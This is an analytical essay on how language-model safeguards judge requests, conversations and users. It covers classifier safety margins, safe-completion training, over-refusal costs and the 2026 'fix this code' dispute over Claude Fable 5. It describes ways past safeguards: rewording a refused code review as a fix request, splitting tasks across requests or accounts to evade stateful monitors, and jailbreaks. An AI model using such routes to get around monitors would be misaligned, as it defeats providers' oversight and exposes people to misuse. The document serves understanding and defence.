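# Action-Level and User-Level Safeguards in Language Models, and the Problem of Indirect Requests

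## What a safeguard can judge: a request, a conversation or a user

Large language models are programs that produce text in response to text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, called providers here, sell access to them for writing, research, programming and other tasks. Most people use a model on the provider's own servers, through a chat page or an API (the interface through which other software sends requests). The provider can therefore check both the requests and the model's responses. Safeguards are the rules and checks that providers use to try to keep a model from helping with serious harm such as malware, fraud or biological weapons.

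Most safeguards judge what someone asks for. They block a request for working ransomware and allow one for a pasta recipe, and few people would dispute either result. Requests are harder to judge when they involve dual use, meaning knowledge or work that serves both protective and harmful ends. An engineer who defends a hospital's network and a criminal who wants to break into it may both need to find the same weakness in the same software. If they ask in the same words, the provider needs other information to tell them apart.

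### The path of a request

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) works from a question like "Which features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognise?" Vaccine researchers and immunology students have good reason to ask it, and so does someone who wants a virus that antibodies miss. Suppose one of these people types it into a hosted model.

Before a provider receives a question, it already has the account's sign-up details, its past use and its owner's acceptance of the terms. Anthropic's Usage Policy, for example, begins with prohibitions that apply to all users and all uses. But an account does not always represent one person, since an API account may belong to a developer whose product serves thousands of people. Anthropic lets developers decide whether to pass on an ID for each of them.

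The question then goes to a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels requests or replies and can block them. An input classifier receives the question and, normally, any earlier conversation. It runs before there is a reply, so its label is in effect a prediction of what the reply would contain.

If the question gets through, the model may still decline to answer. Providers train models to refuse some requests based on the conversation and any standing instructions from the provider or developer. They can also train models to give partial answers instead of refusing outright. In the system card for GPT-5 (the safety document a company publishes with a model), OpenAI describes "safe-completions", a method that trains the model to keep its output safe instead of sorting users by intent. The antibody question might then get a textbook answer without laboratory detail. An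 output classifier checks both the question and the reply, and can block the reply.

In real systems, these stages overlap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its model for general use, describes a probe that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity. A trained classifier then checks only what the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. This presumably saves computing power, which matters because the company's classifiers have to handle trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

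The last check is a review of logged interactions. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for concerns about an account as a whole. It also compares sudden spikes in activity with typical use, and checks its own records against outside reports of attacks. It can then warn the account's owner or close the account. Reviewers at this stage have far more information than was available to any earlier check, but the user has usually received the answer by then.

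### Five units of judgement

These stages differ in technology, but for the present question what matters is how much each takes in at once. From narrow to wide, a check can judge:

- a single request, with nothing around it;
- an exchange, meaning the request and the reply to it;
- a conversation, meaning all the exchanges in one thread and, where the model is an agent that works with software tools, its actions so far;
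- an account, across all its conversations, together with whatever the provider knows about its owner;
- a group of accounts that appear to serve one person or one campaign.

An action-level safeguard is a check whose verdict depends on the request and reply, regardless of who sent the request. A user-level safeguard's verdict depends on who the user is or what the account has done over time. A check that reads a whole conversation is still action-level, because the same conversation from anyone else would get the same verdict. The ordinary monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) is an action-level safeguard in which a language model reads the incoming request with the context so far and scores the request for suspiciousness between 0 and 1. A check that combines separate conversations is user-level, because linking them requires information about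 who sent them.

A monitor is stateful when it judges a request together with earlier ones. The defender in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) has a stateful monitor that tracks a user's queries across separate conversations. OpenAI uses something related in its products. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a "safety context" that combines safety signals across conversations. The term appears in tests on self-harm and violence, where a single message rarely reveals the user's intention.

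A safeguard can judge the widest unit, the user, only when accounts are linkable, meaning the provider can tell that they belong to the same person or group. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes an attacker who tries to get around user-level judgment by opening as many accounts as the job needs and giving each one a harmless-looking piece of it.

### Asking indirectly

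Indirect prompting means asking a model for a task that looks legitimate but whose result serves a purpose the model would refuse if the user stated it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of a phishing email. Its text may be an ordinary reminder of a deadline with a request to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model doesn't see. A model that refused to write all such messages would also have to refuse ordinary office mail and marketing. In decomposition, the user does the same thing over several requests, splitting a task that the model would refuse into parts that are each acceptable alone.

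How much an indirect request matters depends on uplift, which is how much the model adds to what the user could already do with their own tools and knowledge. A well-written email adds little for a con artist who is fluent in the victim's language, but it may help one who writes that language badly a good deal.

A jailbreak, unlike an indirect request, is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards exist to block. Anthropic's account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting that bypass those safeguards. A successful jailbreak produces visibly forbidden text, so the provider can collect such cases, train against them and count how many still work. This is harder with indirect requests, because a successful one produces text that looks harmless, such as an ordinary email.

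Indirect prompt injection is very different from indirect prompting, because the user is the victim rather than the culprit. A third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, to turn an agent away from what its user asked for. OpenAI reports a defence rate of 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra in its internal tests of such attacks, up from 96.23%. A similar score is much harder to define for indirect prompting, because each answer, taken alone, may be the right one to give.

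### Why the same words must get the same verdict

If a check's only input is text, a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner who send the same text get the same verdict. A better classifier would still return one verdict for that text. Randomizing the verdict would not help either, because both senders would have the same chance of refusal.

*Conflux* (2026) proves a version of this for agents' permissions. If a deterministic defence relies only on the user's request and on information that the model represents or produces, it cannot guarantee that it will block every unauthorised action under worst-case behaviour by the model. The proof starts from two runs with the same visible text and the same request, which such a defence has to treat alike. Refusing a question differs from granting a permission, but the step about identical inputs applies to both. The paper also shows that when the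 state of the system is identical in two tasks, only the request, or the model's reading of it, can distinguish them. This result carries over too, so a safeguard that knows a great deal about an account still has to read what the user asks.

People sometimes explain why they are asking, and models give weight to the explanation, but a poisoner can type the same one. Newer training does not necessarily make models more sceptical of such claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser limits, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

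The problem is clearest in what Wybitul calls the dual-use dilemma, in which the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. Wherever a system that judges content alone draws the line, it will refuse some people with good reasons and answer some with bad ones. The usual methods do not solve this problem. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, removes it for everybody. Safety training and separate filters consider context, but they infer it from what the user writes, which an adversary can make up.

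Wybitul proposes tying some answers to verified credentials but reports no experiment. The dilemma follows from what the check receives as input, so no experiment is needed to establish it. The claim that most requests fall into a grey zone between harmless and harmful has weaker support. The paper does not count such requests, and its own scheme would leave most of a model's capabilities open without verification, which suggests that the zone is important but fairly narrow.

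A provider facing this dilemma can still choose which mistakes to make. Anthropic keeps a safety margin, a band of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. This leads to false positives, which are harmless requests or users that a safeguard blocks. Safe-completions make the choice less stark by trimming answers instead of refusing outright, but an expert who needs the detail gets the same trimmed answer as everyone else. For the riskier kinds of security work that professionals do every day, Anthropic identifies the missing information as the answer to "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

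### What a signal about the user adds

A check that has only the question, with no information about the sender, must treat everyone who asks it the same way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a million people send the antibody question and one in 10,000 of them means harm. That makes 100 misusers and 999,900 others. The check can either answer everyone, which helps all 100 misusers, or refuse everyone, which turns away 9,999 innocent people for each misuser it stops.

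Now add a user signal, some pattern in the account's history, that flags 90% of misusers and 0.9% of everyone else.

| (invented numbers) | Misusers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All senders | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 8,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 990,901 |

Refusing only the flagged senders stops 90 of the 100 misusers and turns away about 9,000 other people instead of nearly a million. The number of innocent people refused for each misuser stopped falls from 9,999 to about 100. But only 90 of the 9,089 flagged people, about 1%, are misusers, so anyone who took the flag as proof of guilt would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

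The cause is the low starting rate, since the odds that a sender is a misuser begin at 1 to 9,999. The signal is 100 times as likely to flag a misuser as anyone else (0.9 divided by 0.009), so a flag raises those odds to about 1 to 100. If one sender in 100 asked the question with bad intent, about half of the people flagged by the same signal would be misusers. A user-level check therefore still depends on what someone asks, because the question sets the starting rate. Requiring a flag from a second signal of the same quality would also bring the share to about half, with 81 misusers and 81 others flagged twice, but it would let 19 misusers through instead of 10. These figures hold only if the two signals make their mistakes independently, and two patterns from the same account's log probably would not.

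The sensible response to a flag depends on these proportions. Closing 9,089 accounts to remove 90 misusers would be hard to defend. Giving the same people a more cautious model, or queuing them for human review, would burden them much less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes one such milder measure, in which the company can make the model refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

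### Safety as a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor had made a broader argument about the root of the dilemma a year before Wybitul. They claimed that, with a few exceptions, nobody can determine whether an AI system is safe by examining the model alone, because safety depends on the context in which people use it, and an adversary can hide that context from the model. Their examples included phishing and homework questions, which look like any other questions. Someone running a disinformation campaign can also ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output, just as email scanners defend against phishing.

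They made exceptions for material such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful however it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, objected to blanket statements on either side and argued that some measures work best in the model and others in the system around it. Given these exceptions, the disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest.

Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. This weakens one part of the essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor played down the biological danger, arguing that the information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Anthropic's judgement is a reason to put more safeguards on models than they seemed to want, but it does not affect their point about context, since many of the questions such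 a person would ask would still be ordinary biology.

A point in one of the essay's footnotes has held up better. An analyst has much more to go on when judging an account than when judging query by query, because the account may have made hundreds of queries and sometimes there is an actual attack to serve as evidence of intent. Providers were already doing some of this around that time. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes tracking violations by user and by customer. Providers have since developed this into separate layers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists a conversation monitor, actor-level enforcement and trust-based access alongside the model's own safety training. Anthropic offers verified access, in which users whose identity and work it has checked get the same model that everyone else gets as Fable 5.1, but with looser limits.

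## How Claude Fable 5's safeguards sort single requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could use) better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same underlying ability, so Anthropic relies on safeguards to stop people from misusing that ability while keeping the model available for other work.

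US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models for almost three weeks in June. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list is probably the most detailed public account of action-level rules from any provider, but it describes what Anthropic intends, and real classifiers sometimes block or allow the wrong requests.

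### Four categories of security work

Anthropic trains the classifiers to sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; hiding malware from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test it); writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability); finding vulnerabilities that other models miss | Block until better access controls exist |
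| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging; fixing known vulnerabilities; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow everything, apart from mistakes |

Prohibited use covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, though some of it also has legitimate uses. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use techniques for evading detection. A security team might use them to check whether its own alarms go off. The company blocks such requests anyway because the techniques can do a lot of harm and are common in real attacks.

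Blocking high-risk dual use is harder to justify, because many security professionals do this work every day. If a bank hires a testing firm to break into its network the way a criminal would, the firm's requests will look like a criminal's. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, but a classifier can't check either. Anthropic said it expected to block this category until it could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. The block was therefore a substitute for a user-level safeguard, and it stopped professionals whom such a safeguard would have let through.

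Vulnerability finding falls into two categories, depending on uplift. Defenders need to find weaknesses before they can fix them, and the security community has long held that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic therefore wanted Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, but not the very complex ones that usually take a top expert. It also blocked automatic exploit generation, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or security patch.

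A rule based on uplift makes sense as policy but is awkward to apply to single requests. The same request can move from high-risk to low-risk because another company has released a better model. Someone who submits code for a security review usually doesn't know which vulnerabilities it contains, and an input classifier doesn't have that information either. The model has to do the review before it becomes clear whether the code contains a routine mistake or something only an expert would have noticed. Even then, an output classifier would have to estimate how hard the vulnerability was to find.

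The boundary between low-risk and benign work depends on the chance of abuse. Scanning a public system usually serves defence, but attackers also scan systems before they break in. Debugging is of very little use to an attacker. Anthropic leaves fraud and scams that don't involve malware outside these classifiers, and says that separate classifiers cover some of the topics it leaves out. Phishing to deliver malware is prohibited, but the rule can't catch a request like the one in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which never mentions the attachment.

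When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead. The block therefore mostly withholds the extra capability of Fable 5, although Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards and may also refuse. This fits a policy built around uplift, because an attacker loses the help that only the stronger model could have added, while a legitimate user gets a weaker answer.

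### The safety margin

A classifier will confuse some requests near the boundaries of its categories, however carefully the provider defines them. A provider might have the classifier score each request by how dangerous it looks, then block everything above a threshold. No threshold would separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, because some harmful requests look fairly innocent and some harmless ones look alarming. If the provider sets the threshold where requests start to look ambiguous, the more innocent-looking harmful ones get through. Anthropic creates its safety margin by setting the threshold lower, at scores typical of harmless requests, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

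Invented figures show what each further move costs. Imagine a million requests about cybersecurity, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Margin (invented numbers) | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5,000 |
| Moderate | 30 | 30,000 |
| Wide | 10 | 120,000 |

Going from no margin to a moderate one stops 70 more harmful requests and blocks 25,000 more harmless ones, or about 360 harmless requests for each harmful one. Going from moderate to wide stops only 20 more harmful requests and blocks another 90,000 harmless ones, or 4,500 for each. The ratio rises because the harmful requests that are easiest to catch are caught first. If the provider thinks one harmful answer does as much damage as 1,000 mistaken blocks, it should choose the moderate margin. If a more capable model raises that figure to 10,000, it should choose the wide one.

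Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and the tradeoff between misses and false positives suggests why. The model could do more damage in the wrong hands, so a miss was more serious. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, so a false positive was less disruptive. The company also wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available, and a crude classifier with a wide margin was ready sooner than a precise one. In biology, Fable 5 launched with almost all queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was a delay of weeks or months for everybody.

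The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak gets a request slightly past the classifier, it probably unlocks something harmless that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic thought the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor in this way. But a wide margin does much less against indirect prompting, because it catches requests that look slightly suspicious, and a request for ordinary programming work in ordinary words may be far from the threshold.

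A provider can reduce false positives without giving up protection by training a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it did this for biology in August 2026. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules for what to block and what to allow, and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly got through, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback.

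Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. That is encouraging, but users would see the same 85% fall in blocks if the company had only moved the threshold. To tell whether the classifier itself improved, an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests each version missed on the same test.

### One answer for everyone who might ask

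The model faces the same problem as the classifier when it decides whether to answer. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from the model, Anthropic notes that Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given context, and ask which way of responding would be best overall. The chosen response then works as a policy for all of those people.

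Sorting a single request depends on estimating what share of its senders mean harm and how much the answer would help them compared with everyone else. Anthropic says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to hurt others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little damage with the answer or because it is very useful to the rest. A question about how pickpockets distract people might be one of these, since thieves would learn little from the answer and travellers would benefit.

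The safety margin rests on this same calculation, which seems right for a system that sees only text. It explains why a model can reasonably refuse an honest expert without accusing her of anything, since the refusal concerns everyone who might have sent her message.

This approach is weak because the group of people sending a given request changes. People who want to misuse a model can learn which wordings it answers and use those. Suppose a request for help with a spreadsheet comes from a fraudster one time in 100,000. The best policy is to answer, even if fraudsters learn to ask that way and their share rises to one in 10,000. The model can reason perfectly well about each message and still help every fraudster who asks that way. A better estimate of the average sender would not change this, because answering is right for the average sender.

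### Grading the reply

OpenAI changed a different part of the process with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier safety training taught models to either comply or refuse, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this works for openly malicious requests but is brittle when the intent is unclear. The model may give full detail to a malicious user it judges innocent, or refuse an innocent user it judges malicious.

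Safe-completion training grades the reply instead. During reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and learns from their scores, one grade measures how well the reply complies with the safety policy and another how helpful it is. The training multiplies the two. Suppose a question about a dangerous chemical reaction gets three candidate replies:

- full instructions, with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0, score 0;
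- a bare refusal, with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a safety of 1, scores 0.2;
- a general explanation with advice on safe handling, at 0.7 and 1, scores 0.7.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the training multiplies the grades. If it added them instead, a high grade for helpfulness could make up for a low grade for safety. With multiplication, the model does best by being as helpful as it can within the policy. It can also earn credit for helpfulness by explaining what it won't do and offering a safe alternative.

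Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. They also ran a controlled comparison of the two training methods. In OpenAI's own measurements, safe-completion training made models safer, especially on dual-use prompts, and more helpful. When their responses were unsafe, they tended to be less severe. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled comparison makes it more likely that the training method caused the improvement.

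Like Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model, safe-completion training gives users something between a full answer and a refusal. Neither does much about indirect prompting, because the text of a phishing email can be safe and helpful by any standard a grader could apply to it, in which case the phisher gets it in full.

### What mistaken blocks cost

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal, and they usually measure it with questions that sound dangerous but aren't. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such prompts, including one about how to kill a process on a computer. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. Tests of this kind show whether a model overreacts to alarming words, but they are less useful for judging how it treats a security professional whose request really does resemble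 an attack.

More recent results for Claude suggest that the classifiers now block more harmless requests than the model itself refuses. In Anthropic's standard safety tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. But the public Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards than Mythos 5.1, and its classifiers still blocked some harmless work by design.

The early reports about Fable 5 were much worse. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a switch to a weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer, but the article described the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the safeguards rerouted his routine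 work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so at least some of these blocks were mistakes by the company's own standard. When Anthropic brought the model back, it added an improved classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

At launch, Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Lee's experience is consistent with that figure. If security work made up 2% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, they would add only two percentage points to the overall rate. The average over all users can therefore be low even though the interruptions fall mainly on security professionals, the people who fix vulnerabilities. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* describes the same problem for both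 network defenders and researchers who study attacks.

These interventions also have a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of them (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). If legitimate users move to a provider with weaker safeguards, the stricter provider loses their business without making anyone safer.

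Users can see when a fallback happens. Anthropic originally planned to degrade Fable 5's answers to users who seemed to be asking for help building leading language models, without telling them. Critics objected that this would undermine research and make the model hard to trust, and within days the company replaced the plan with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. A hidden safeguard gives attackers less information about where the threshold is, but users it wrongly affects may mistake a deliberately poor answer for the model's best effort and so have no reason to complain. Anthropic would then lose one of its main ways of learning about false positives.

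### How the rules have changed

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it began allowing all users to search source code for vulnerabilities, so the classifiers no longer had to predict whether a code review might find something unusually difficult. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyber work, but it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Some of that decrease may come from better classifiers and some from allowing work that Anthropic used to restrict, but the figure doesn't separate the two.

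In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that the conservative safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". Under its summer policy, Anthropic had not intended to block all cybersecurity activity, and the lists of permitted work suggest that the policy changed less than this wording implies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the general models could still review code, patch known issues, sort security alerts and look for vulnerabilities in source code that the user owns. "Cyber work" here seems to mean the specialised work of security professionals, most of which the summer rules already restricted.

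Malware analysis is an exception. In mid-2026 Anthropic listed malware reverse engineering as benign, so any block on it would have been a false positive. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for customers, warned that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on the general models and told professionals to apply for verified access. A later version of the page also lists incident response among the uses of verified access, though it doesn't say that the general models block it. Either the company changed its mind about malware analysis or it couldn't get the classifiers to work as intended. In both cases, an analyst can lose access to a stronger model in the middle of an investigation.

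The safeguards seem to stop openly offensive work. Help Net Security reports that in a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations, the default safeguards blocked all 50 attempts, five at each of ten challenges, at the first prompt. This is good evidence about users who ask for an attack, but not about users whose requests look like maintenance.

The number of blocks has continued to fall. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, with decreases of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. It now has the access controls it was waiting for in the summer, and has used them to relax the rules for people it has checked. Fable 5.2 still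 blocks penetration testing and exploit generation for everyone else, whose requests look the same as they did before.

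## The "fix this code" dispute over Fable 5

Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 after a dispute over how it responded to a reworded request. Amazon researchers had found that the model refused to review certain code for security issues but agreed to fix the same code, which meant finding the flaws in it. The US government treated this as a security risk, while many security professionals thought the model had done ordinary defensive work.

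### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection. On Thursday night Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' findings. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

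The two sides give conflicting accounts of how much warning Anthropic had on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the model down, without explaining the threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a third version from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In all three accounts, Anthropic thought the problem too minor to justify a withdrawal.

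The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had never extended export controls to AI models and access to them in this way. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

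The directive was in effect a user-level rule based on citizenship. Because Anthropic had built Fable 5's main safeguards to evaluate requests rather than users, it could comply only by treating all users as foreign.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would use it. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

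### What is known about the Amazon report

Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government, and its researchers' report appears to be unpublished. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

Moussouris describes the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code and took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

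Anthropic gives a similar account but adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris mentions only the test scripts. They may be describing the same output, but this isn't clear from the public accounts. The distinction matters because Anthropic's rules treat writing exploits as much more dangerous than fixing code.

All the parties had something at stake. Anthropic wanted its product back, and it chose the reviewer. Moussouris had spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work from an earlier set of export controls, so she probably already had firm views on them before reading the report. She also serves on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose decision she was criticising. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown, which makes its warning somewhat more credible. It is unclear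 why Amazon ran the tests, though one unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for feedback on the model.

The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. Earlier in the year it had designated the company a supply chain risk after a disagreement over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that this dispute was related to the export controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security concerns were driving the decision, though he thinks some restrictions on exporting AI models may be justified.

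Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter in their conversations. If the suspicion was right, the case for acting quickly was much stronger than the Amazon report alone suggests.

### Defensive work or a bypass

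Moussouris argued that the technique worked because the requests were defensive. Defenders need a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and a model can't deliberately fix a flaw it hasn't found. She concluded that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed, adding that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

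This shows that the ability is useful, but not that it is safe for everyone to have. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that an attacker could use the same process to spot vulnerabilities, because the model has to find them before it can fix them. Moussouris accepted that attackers look for the same bugs. She argued that defenders gain more if they can find them faster, and that foreign and openly downloadable models, which US export controls cannot reach, would soon match Fable 5 anyway.

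She also said that the technique "is not a guardrail bypass", which is harder to accept. Fable 5 had refused to say what was wrong with the code, and the researchers got much of that information by asking for something else. This is close to indirect prompting, except that the refused request was probably harmless.

Anthropic took a position between the two. It called this a borderline case, in which the technique had produced behaviour that the safety margin blocks as a precaution. Its published list classes fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, and looking for vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk, though the classifiers often block the latter. A classifier can treat these requests differently even though they draw on much the same knowledge.

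This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic published the list only after the dispute. On 12 June, officials could see that the model had refused one request and answered another that revealed similar information. They could not have learned from any public rule that the refusal was only a precaution. Blocking many harmless requests makes a model safer in some respects, but it also makes harmless failures look more alarming.

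### What the comparison with weaker models shows

Anthropic's best evidence came from comparing Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. An attacker targeting that particular code would therefore have gained little or nothing from Fable 5.

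About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter calling for the controls to be lifted. They knew AI tools, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so the letter is better evidence of what AI models could generally do in June than of what Amazon had found. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, later reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models.

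The comparison also has a limit that neither side seems to have discussed. Anthropic showed that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's test, but a test that all the models can pass doesn't show what else the strongest one could find. Asking Fable 5 to fix other code might still reveal flaws that the weaker models would miss.

This matters for the government's argument because Sacks's concern, as Tom's Hardware reports it, was that the guardrails are what separate the public model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. If Fable 5 repaired a subtle flaw that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot, the user would get the kind of help that Anthropic most wanted to withhold. An evaluator could measure how often this happens by testing Fable 5 only on flaws of that kind. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris reports such a test, though Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities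 unique to Mythos.

Even a bad result would not have given users all of Mythos 5's capabilities. Kahn notes that Mythos stood out because it could find several vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack on its own, and the reported technique did not unlock that ability. A patch that reveals one flaw is still far from a working attack on a company's network.

The government says it had its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that other departments did not review the letter. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily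 strong. Both accounts could be true, since a strong safeguard can still be too weak for a very dangerous model. Outsiders would need to see the evaluation to judge whether that was the case here.

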